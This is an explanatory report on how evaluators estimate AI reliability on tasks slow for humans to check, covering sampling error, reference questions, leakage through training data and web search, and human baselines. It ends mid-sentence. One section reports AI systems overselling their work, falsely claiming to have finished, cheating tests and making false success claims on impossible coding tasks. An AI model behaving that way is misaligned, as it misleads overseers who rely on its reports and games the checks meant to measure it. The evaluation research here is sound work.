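# How evaluators gain confidence in AI performance on tasks that are slow for humans to check

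## What makes a task slow to check, and what an evaluator needs to find out

An evaluation of an AI system estimates how well the system does some kind of work, so that people can decide how far to rely on it. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a program can score in seconds. But AI systems now also do work without an answer key, such as answering open research questions, replicating experiments, writing proofs and recommending strategies. These tasks are slow to check, and a competent person may need days or weeks to establish whether one output is right. An evaluator therefore has time to verify only a few outputs and has to estimate how good the rest are.

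The evaluator wants to estimate reliability, which is the share of outputs of a stated kind that are correct, or good enough for their use. The evaluator has to state the kind of output because a system that summarises clinical trials accurately may still be poor at spotting which trial had a faulty control group, and a single figure for "medical research" would hide the difference.

### Why benchmarks work, and where they stop working

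In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard benchmark design as a dataset, an answer key and a grading step. People write the questions, the answers are correct by design, and every item has the same format and tests a defined skill. Almost all of the expense comes at the start, because once somebody has worked out the answers, any number of systems can take the test for little more than the cost of running them.

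When answers are quick to score, evaluators can ask more questions and so measure performance more precisely. If a system answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points with 50 questions and 1.3 with 1,000.

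Suppose a system has answered 1,000 research questions, an expert needs 40 hours to check each answer properly, and the evaluator has 2,000 expert hours available. Checking every answer would take 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person, so the evaluator can check only 50. If 40 of 50 randomly chosen answers are right, the best estimate of reliability is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The evaluator cannot tell whether the system fails one time in ten or three times in ten, and still does not know which of the other 950 answers are wrong. Splitting the 50 checks evenly across five kinds of question makes the estimate for each kind even less precise, with a standard error of nearly 13 points.

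In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had AI agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and found that grading a single attempt could take a human expert tens of hours. They had divided the replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Each paper had 416 requirements on average, so grading one attempt at an average paper could take up to about 104 hours. The team made 646 runs, too many for experts to grade by hand, so they built an AI judge to grade them.

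To avoid slow checking, people who build benchmarks tend to pick tasks that are quick to score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, give this as one reason a benchmark score can misstate what a system does in real use, because benchmark tasks come with exact specifications and automatic grading, and much real work has neither. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, uses tasks that typically take under ten minutes to score. It lists this as a limitation, because such tasks may not represent frontier research, so the scores may make AI systems look better than they are.

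### Four kinds of task

How long a task takes to do is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) sets software tasks that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as reproducing an existing code library. The results are quick to check because automated tests score them, along with an AI agent that operates the finished program's interface on some tasks. This made 1,300 trial runs feasible.

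A slow-to-check task has no such shortcut. For example, a report might conclude from sixty clinical trials that a treatment helps only older patients. A reviewer would have to find the trials, confirm that the report describes them correctly, rerun the pooled analysis and search for trials the report left out. After a week or so, the reviewer would know whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and a second competent reviewer would probably agree.

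Some tasks are slow to check because the outcome lies in the future. If a system puts a 30% chance on a central bank cutting interest rates by next June, even experts can't establish today whether the cut will happen, but anyone will be able to look it up next June. Checking whether 30% was the right number would take many forecasts. Sometimes waiting for the outcome is not an option either. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, raises the case of tasks that are unsafe to verify because the only way to learn the outcome is to run the risk.

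Extra time does not reliably help people answer some questions, such as which research programme a field should back for the next decade. They can deliberate for a year and all still be wrong.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

In May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed terms for this last kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly describes the crisp end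 as "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether some metric improved.

The Institute also distinguishes tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the outputs is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down an exact rule for it, but it is easy to supervise because people judge it well. Deciding what a research paper implies can be both fuzzy and hard to supervise, and Bowkis and colleagues call such work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

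Adding reviewers reduces random error but not error that the reviewers share. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each pair of AI-written research reports, and two experts who saw the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The study covered just ten pairs, and the low agreement could be noise that a larger panel would average out or a problem that more reviewers would not fix. As an example of shared error, Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous ether, a medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Asking more physicists in 1880 would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer. Training can make the problem worse, because when developers train a system on human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

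Neither distinction is about how long a task takes to check. A research-level proof may take weeks even though it is crisp, while the bus example is fuzzy and takes a second. Real assignments also mix the kinds. One strategy memo may contain a forecast, factual claims that a reviewer can verify in a week, and a ranking of priorities that no reviewer can certify. An evaluator does better to score those parts separately, because a single grade for the memo would mean something different for each.

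### Slow checking is a problem of cost

An evaluator with enough resources can determine whether some answers to slow-to-check tasks are correct. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published, and obtained 39 proofs. Thirty expert mathematicians then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written which. Each proof had at least two referees. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that passed.

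The referees also repeatedly noticed that the AI proofs explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A hurried reader would have seen mostly the detail. This is the main reason an evaluator cannot simply replace a 40-hour check with a one-hour check.

Expert verdicts are imperfect too, even on clear-cut work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the First Proof referee reports to test automatic proof checkers. It first dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. Of roughly 30 proofs, 16 remained, 13 of them flawed and 3 correct. Some of the disagreement may have been about labels, since First Proof used four grades and some referees asked about the boundaries between them. An evaluator who wants two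 independent reviewers for every output can check only 25 outputs in the 2,000 hours, instead of 50.

An evaluator can score a slow-to-check task directly a few dozen times. This isn't possible for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over because nobody can score the task itself. Even 25 true measurements let the evaluator check a random sample of new outputs or test a shortcut, such as whether results on easier questions predict results on hard ones (easy-to-hard generalisation), or whether AI help lets reviewers judge well in less time (scalable oversight). Questions that people have already investigated at length can serve as reference questions, and much of the slow work on them is already done.

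How the evaluator picks the outputs matters as much as how many there are. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. They note that this kind of success shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions, but may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

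### Can the system do the work, and does it?

An evaluator needs to find out whether a system can do the task and whether it applies that ability when nobody can check its work soon. A correct output requires both. A full check of an output doesn't separate them, because a wrong answer counts against reliability whether the system lacked the skill or skipped the difficult part. But the two failures have different remedies. A system that lacks the skill needs more training or an easier assignment, while one that cuts corners may improve with different instructions or with training that no longer rewards cutting corners.

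Tests on quick-to-check tasks can settle the first question but mislead evaluators on the second, because a system may take care only where its training included a dependable check. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described this pattern in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, stop early while claiming to have finished, and often barely seem to try on conceptual work that is very hard to check. He saw these problems mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not, which suggests that the problems were not always due to a lack of ability.

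This is one person's account, mainly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models, and Greenblatt notes that he uses the models in unusually demanding ways. Some measurements are consistent with his account. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on coding tasks with no possible solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those rates come from impossible tasks, so they do not transfer to ordinary work. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would become much rarer within a year. He thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where an evaluator has the least evidence.

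### Why the problem is pressing

The stakes rise as people stop checking AI systems' work. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt argues that avoiding reliance on AI systems will become steadily less competitive and less feasible as the systems improve. He considers a scenario in which people eventually hand over virtually all of the work of building safer successor systems, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He asks how to make such a handover go better, especially if it happens in a hurry.

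Much of that work is messy and conceptual, and a good record on programming problems would be little evidence that a system can do it well. Greenblatt therefore wants behavioural tests, which observe what a system does, to cover tasks "we actually wouldn't have been able to check". Nobody can score those tasks directly, so part of the testing has to establish that good performance on tasks people can score carries over to them.

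Long trials are easier to run than to check. Greenblatt estimates that AI systems working at 50 times human speed could complete, as a test, a project that would take many people several years. But in some fields, experts would then need many months or even years to verify the result. In others, such as philosophy, he thinks that more effort does not produce a highly accurate answer. He suggests improving systems against cheap, rough tests and occasionally running expensive, more accurate ones.

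All of these methods assume that the system does not deliberately act differently when it is being tested. Redwood Research's post makes the same assumption and leaves the danger of such behaviour to separate work. Even under that assumption, Greenblatt expects behavioural tests to give developers a decent signal for improving their systems, but not a high level of assurance.

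## Collecting hard questions that people have already investigated

Each reference question comes with a reference answer, which is the conclusion its investigators reached. Comparing a system's answer with the reference answer usually takes much less time than working out from scratch whether the system is right, and the evaluator can reuse the reference answer for every new system.

In the running example, checking 50 outputs from one system takes all 2,000 expert hours, and checking 50 from the next system would take another 2,000. Suppose the experts instead spend the first 2,000 hours establishing the answers to 50 questions, and comparing each new answer with the stored one takes an hour. Testing five systems then takes 2,250 hours instead of 10,000.

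The one-hour comparison is realistic only when the answer can be judged by its conclusion, such as "the treatment helps only older patients". When the argument itself matters, an expert has to read every new attempt. In the second batch of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues had a correct solution to every problem but still needed expert referees to check the AI proofs, because a proof can be correct without resembling the known one. Having the solutions did save the referees from solving the problems themselves.

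Checking new outputs can add questions to the collection. A reviewer who spends 40 hours on one output often ends up knowing the right answer, and if the reviewer writes it down, evaluators can use the question to test later systems.

### Greenblatt's proposals for work that is slow to check

In his post on deferring to AI systems, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests testing a system in a field that resembles the work developers care about but that people understand better. His example is string theory, which physicists have already researched extensively. The system would start from an early state of the field, and people could check its progress because they know what came later. This works only if the system was not trained on the later results, so developers would have to filter its training data or train a model from scratch on data with a very early cutoff.

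He expects analogies of this kind to allow the most thorough testing, though setting them up could take a lot of work. He also thinks success in such a field would be weaker evidence about making good strategic decisions, which are harder to test with historical examples.

Using unpublished research avoids the problem that an AI system may have seen the findings in its training data. Greenblatt names two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Both hold unpublished work that may resemble the hardest-to-check research people would want AI systems to do. An evaluator could test whether a system reproduces the findings or improves on them.

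Greenblatt also proposes narrower exams, in which a system has to reproduce human judgements on a few conceptual problems or at least justify its own. For frequent testing, a second AI could judge how close an answer is to a human one. But the best answer may differ from the human's best guess, so optimising a system for closeness could make it worse. He thinks such rough scores can show whether a change improved a system, but not how good the system is in absolute terms.

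Some tasks have verifiable outputs even though doing them well takes the same abilities as work nobody can check. Greenblatt gives forecasting as an example. Developers would give the system large resources, ask for its best forecasts, and score them against held-out data, without ever having trained it directly to forecast accurately.

All of this depends on human labour and good taste, and Greenblatt expects it to be a mess if developers have to do it in a few months. That is a reason to start collecting reference questions early, since an investigation can take people a year.

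### Where the questions come from

An evaluator can commission investigations specifically for the evaluation. This is the most expensive option, but the evaluator chooses the questions and can keep the answers private. For example, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. After execution, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI-generated ideas than for the human ones. On many measures the human ideas ended up ahead, reversing the ranking from reviews of the written ideas alone.

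Evaluators can save money by using research that somebody else has already funded. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. They add that evaluators could use weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more research has been completed since those cutoffs. Evaluators have to block the system from finding the results online, and they can't reuse a question on newer models whose training data include the answer.

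Finished research can supply known answers even for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. For example, physicists in 1880 could not have graded a report that doubted the ether. After the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, people could grade it using later evidence instead of the judgement of the time.

Evaluators can run a more realistic test by using results that researchers have found but not yet published, because the system can then search the whole web without finding the answer. Evaluators need the researchers' cooperation and have to finish the test before the results are published.

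Bowkis and colleagues also propose using the records of finished projects. The evaluator would give a system the intermediate documents, meeting notes and code, and measure how well it continues the project compared with people. This would test mid-project decisions, such as whether to abandon a failing approach, which a test of final answers can miss. They suggest this for future research and report no results.

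Sometimes evaluators can rely on an institution that already judges human work. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Those criteria came from decades of human practice, so the evaluators did not have to invent their own. Epoch AI suggests using law reviews, conferences and writing contests in the same way.

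### Tests with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

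The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the questions for the agents, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and access to the web. These researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

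The agents did all of the engineering, including debugging their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals inside the model before concluding that no such signal could work.

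Nguyen could make that objection quickly because he had worked on the same question himself. Ordinary peer review is a weaker check. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

However, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The team studied only two papers because each review took days. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers reproduced nearly all the same failures, but both models now have successors, and testing those on the same questions would again take days of the authors' time.

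*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) is a set of ten mathematics questions from the team's own research, published in February. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, which the team posted online in encrypted form and revealed about a week later. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and nobody formally graded the results. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and the organisers sometimes could not tell how much the AI had done by itself.

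For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves. Before that, an expert refereed each human solution, and the contributors tried their problems on several AI models under a guarantee that the providers would keep no data. These trials eliminated two candidate problems, because a model immediately reduced one to a known result and an AI search found a reference from which the other followed quickly.

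First Proof (2026) released the results of the third batch on 14 October. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems and cost $1,888 to run. It is a harness, meaning software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Wrong answers could earn negative scores, while submitting nothing scored zero. One system declined to answer five problems.

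*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) has since reused the third batch to test another harness. The contributors' descriptions of their solutions were removed from the problem pages, and a language model compared the harness's results with the published answers. This takes much less effort than assembling thirty referees, but according to the paper, this grading method compares statements and does not review proofs.

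### Asking a system to predict results

An evaluator can ask a system to predict the outcome of an experiment that researchers have already run. The evaluator can then score the prediction in seconds, even if the experiment took weeks.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared experts with an AI system at predicting which of two research ideas had worked better. On 45 pairs of ideas, the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap is seven pairs, and the system's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction and might have done better with a day.

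Asking a system to choose between two ideas does not show how large an effect it predicts. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) therefore collected 288 ideas for eight machine-learning tasks, measured how much each idea changed the score, and asked five recent models to predict the result. Measuring every idea matters because published papers mostly report ideas that worked, so a system could do well on questions drawn from them by always predicting success.

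*SciPredict* (2026) used natural-science experiments from papers published after March 2025 and switched off web search so the models could not look up the results. Human experts predicted only about 20% of the outcomes correctly, but they were well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right.

Predicting which experiments will succeed is only part of research ability. A system may do this well and still give up on its best idea after one weak experiment, as the agents in the NeurIPS test did.

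### What to store with each question

The evaluator should store more than the final verdict. For the report on sixty clinical trials from the previous section, a record might look like this:

| What to store | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The evidence does not support a benefit only for older patients | Scoring the conclusion |
| Reasons | Two trials had faulty control groups, and the effect disappears without them | Telling a sound answer from a lucky one |
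| Rubric | Finds both faulty trials; reruns the pooled analysis; searches for missing trials | Giving partial credit consistently |
| Hours spent | 46 hours, two reviewers | Planning budgets and setting the human baseline |
| Remaining doubt | 10% chance that the verdict is wrong, mostly because of one unpublished trial | Choosing which answers to recheck first |

Scoring attempts against a detailed rubric can reveal progress that pass-or-fail verdicts miss. One researcher gave 12 models, released over a span of three years, three attempts each at reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. In the experiment, two debaters argue about which digit an image shows, and a judge sees only six pixels. The researcher scored the attempts against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Pass-or-fail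 verdicts alone would have shown almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump. This was a single task, so other tasks may show a different pattern.

*PACE* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics. It tests whether systems can reconstruct 51 proofs from 24 published papers, and scores their attempts against 331 checkpoints, an average of about 6.5 per proof.

A rubric that follows the investigators' method too closely will penalise a system that reaches a correct answer another way. On three problems in the second batch of First Proof, AI systems produced novel arguments that differed from the human solutions. The rubric should therefore separate what every correct answer must contain from the steps the investigators happened to take.

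The time people spent on a problem is at best a rough guide to its difficulty. One second-batch problem took its contributors four to five weeks, but an AI system solved it with a new approach. Another took about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it. A third was a variant of a conjecture that the contributor had worked on intermittently for about four years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof. Evaluators should therefore also record what related work was public at the time of the test.

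### Comparing the system with people

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same questions. A system that correctly predicts only 25% of experimental outcomes still outperforms experts who predict about 20%. If a system answers 80% of the reference questions correctly and skilled people given the same time answer 95%, replacing those people with the system would make the work worse.

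The people in a human baseline must be competent but must not know the answer, which rules out the original investigators. They also need enough time and the same material as the AI system. A baseline that allows nine minutes per prediction measures first impressions, but the more relevant comparison may be with someone who would spend a week on the question.

"Equal time" can mean equal hours or equal cost, and for AI systems the two differ greatly. First Proof allowed each system 24 hours, and within that limit GPT-6 Astra's work on ten problems cost $36. The evaluator should report both hours and cost and say which one the comparison holds equal.

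A full human baseline for 50 questions at 40 hours each would take another 2,000 hours. A baseline on ten randomly chosen questions takes 400 hours and is reusable. It gives only a rough human score, but it also tests the reference answers. If four of ten competent people reach a different conclusion from the original investigators, the evaluator should re-examine the question before counting the system's disagreement as an error.

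### What a score on 50 questions supports

Suppose a system answers 45 of 50 reference questions correctly. The best estimate of its reliability is 90%, but luck affects which 50 questions are in the test. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the plausible range of a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of correct answers, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=0.9$ and $n=50$, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The system may fail one time in five or one time in 25.

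Even a perfect score on 50 questions is compatible with a failure rate near 6%. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent questions is $(1-f)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 5.8%. To lower that limit from 5.8% to 1%, the evaluator would need 299 questions without a failure. At 40 hours each, that is almost 12,000 hours of investigation, which is more plausible for a collection that several organisations build over years than for one evaluation.

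Smaller tests support much weaker conclusions. GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten in the third batch is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and the two rejections in the NeurIPS test are compatible with one as high as 78%. The agents' logs, which repeatedly show how the agents abandoned good ideas, are better evidence than the count of rejections.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. The 51 tasks in *PACE* come from 24 papers, and a system that misunderstands a paper may fail every task taken from it. If results on tasks from the same paper had a correlation of 0.5, the 51 tasks would provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

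Reusing the same questions helps when an evaluator compares two systems. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third First Proof batch than in the second, but the problems had changed, so some of the gain could be because the third batch was easier. When both systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can look only at those that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are six such questions and the newer system is right on all of them, two equally good systems would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. With five such questions, the figure is about 6%.

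### Questions that people managed to settle

A larger collection reduces chance error but does not make the questions representative. The questions people settle, rather than give up on, tend to have usable data, a clear criterion or a short argument. The questions that matter most to the evaluator may have none of these.

First Proof describes part of this selection explicitly. Abouzaid and colleagues restricted the first questions to ones with short proofs because the AI systems then available were limited. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works whose main results they considered beyond those systems. They also tested only the last stage of mathematical research, after someone has found the right question and framework.

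Results on open problems suggest that models can do much worse on them than on settled ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 open conjectures, with one attempt at each, and four other models resolved none. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested seven AI configurations on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Reviewers judged that GPT-6 Astra, which did best, had solved about 14% on average. The same model solved seven of the ten First Proof problems, which people had already solved. The tests also differ in budget and grading, so the gap cannot be attributed to selection alone, but a score on settled questions is not a reliable estimate of a score on open ones.

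AI systems settle some open questions. The journalist Siobhan Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated mathematical findings on 6 October 2026, some of which it later corrected or withdrew. A list of successes is weak evidence of reliability unless readers also know how many problems the system attempted. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have made.

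Selection can also make a test harder than real work. None of the models used to screen the second First Proof batch solved any of the ten final problems, though they could surely have proved many easier statements that mathematicians need every day.

To limit the problem, an evaluator can draw the questions at random from the work that matters before anyone knows which ones people will settle. Experts then spend up to a fixed number of hours on each, and the evaluator keeps the failures on record. Suppose that they settle 35 of 50 questions and the system is right on 32 of those. Its score on settled questions is 91%. If $R_u$ is its unknown reliability on the other 15, its reliability on the whole set is

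$$R = 0.64 + 0.30\,R_u$$

which lies anywhere between 64% and 94%, before any allowance for chance. An evaluator who quietly dropped the 15 questions would have reported 91%. It is better to keep them along with the system's answers, because later research may settle some of them and the evaluator can then score those answers at little cost.

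## Keeping reference questions valid when they are reused

Reusing a reference question saves the hours it would take to work out the answer to a new one, but it carries risks. The system may be exposed to the answer before the test. Developers may pick the version of a system that happens to do well on these questions. If the stored answer is wrong, every later test that uses it repeats the mistake.

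### Answers the system has already seen

Leakage means that a system gets the answers from its training data or its research tools instead of working them out. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects, is a well-documented case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did so when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the fixes while asking, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

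An answer can also show signs of leakage if it contains a detail that nobody could have inferred from the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Evaluators can look for the same sign in research answers. If a report on sixty clinical trials cites a figure that appears only in the investigators' own write-up, the system probably had access to that write-up.

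*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a forecasting system can benefit from an answer without having memorised it. The paper uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose that a forecast made without leaked information would be 40% and the event happened. The score is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. If a vague memory of later news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

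Using questions settled after the model's knowledge cutoff, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, reduces this risk. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) advise caution in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, because developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and the date may leave out data collected after the main training run. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, replied that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a good guess, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit.

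A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because its weights rarely change after release. Evaluators can instead leave a buffer of a few months after the cutoff. They should also record when each answer became public. Epoch AI (2026) does this for its set of open Erdős problems, 17 of which have since been solved. As of 29 October, the latest published cutoff among the models it had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions.

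### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not enough

Evaluators often test for leakage by comparing a model's score on questions settled before its cutoff with its score on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried this comparison where leakage should have been impossible, using only forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of five leading models still did significantly better on the older of these questions. A model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff, and this knowledge goes stale. Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators cannot separate this effect from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions they have. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage.

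One remedy is to add a control model that cannot have seen any of the answers but whose knowledge becomes outdated in a similar way. Suppose the tested model scores 90% on questions settled before its cutoff and 75% on later ones, while the control scores 80% and 72%. The tested model drops by 15 points and the control by 8, so the estimated leakage is 7 points. Zhang and Stadie checked this method by planting leaked answers in one of two twin models. The method detected the planted leakage and found none in the clean twin.

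However, this needs far more than 50 questions. With 25 in each group, the standard error of the 7-point estimate is about 16 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to fail on the same questions. An evaluator with a small collection will learn more by probing individual questions. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank statements, gives a model only a date and asks about an outcome it could know only from later text. Similarly, an evaluator can withhold the evidence for a research question and ask for the conclusion. A correct answer is suspicious only if an informed person would have been unlikely to guess it, so the evaluator should compare the model's answers with informed people's guesses rather than with chance.

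### Leakage through web search

A system with web access may find the answer during the test. Many evaluators rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes, asking only for pages from before each question opened. On Google, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and searches for 41% returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

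An AI model then answered 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, using different sets of pages. With leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With only the pages that leaked strongly or completely, its score was 0.108. The same model had classified the pages for leaks, so it may have misread some of them in the same way both times, though its labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

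Checking the date printed on a page does not solve the problem, because the page may include later information. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 contained launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a related-stories box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal an answer. For example, a timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

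Search engines also rank old pages by what people later found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. They also note that filtering out every page with later information can make a question easier, because the original version of a page may have contained misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh.

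A safer method is to let the system search only a copy of the web frozen before the answer became public. Without such a copy, evaluators have to work out when the material was written. Lukas Finnveden discusses this problem for "past-casting" (testing forecasts on events that have already happened) in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He suggests checking whether a page appears in an older crawl (a bulk copy of the web), reading its metadata, or having an AI model estimate the date from the text. One forecasting team instead allowed only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web.

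Finnveden doesn't think the pages have to be dated perfectly. Mistaking an old page for a new one only deprives the system of some material. A new page mistaken for an old one may also be acceptable if it is very hard to recognise as new, because it then probably reveals little about later events. This is reasonable for general background reading, but a misdated page could still contain the reference answer, so an evaluator should search the frozen copy for each answer before the test.

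### Questions that give themselves away

Sometimes a question's inclusion in the collection reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no if it has the date and the information that the question has been settled. In one forecasting dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason.

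The answer to a reference question can sometimes be inferred from the question's inclusion in a collection. Suppose a collection contains only settled questions, and one asks whether a treatment introduced ten years ago has any effect after 20 years. The answer must be no, because only an early failure could have settled the question already. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which people could have established any of the possible answers by now.

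The evaluator also has to keep the collection out of future training data. OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind a password and adding a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the documents and exclude them from training. A canary string works only if developers filter for it, and it doesn't help them exclude a research paper elsewhere that contains the same answer.

### Picking the best of many variants

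Even if no answer leaks, a collection becomes less informative when developers use it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose a developer builds 20 variants with different instructions or settings and runs them all on the same 50 questions. Every variant is truly 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 90% on average. A single variant has only a 4.8% chance of getting at least 45 questions right, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

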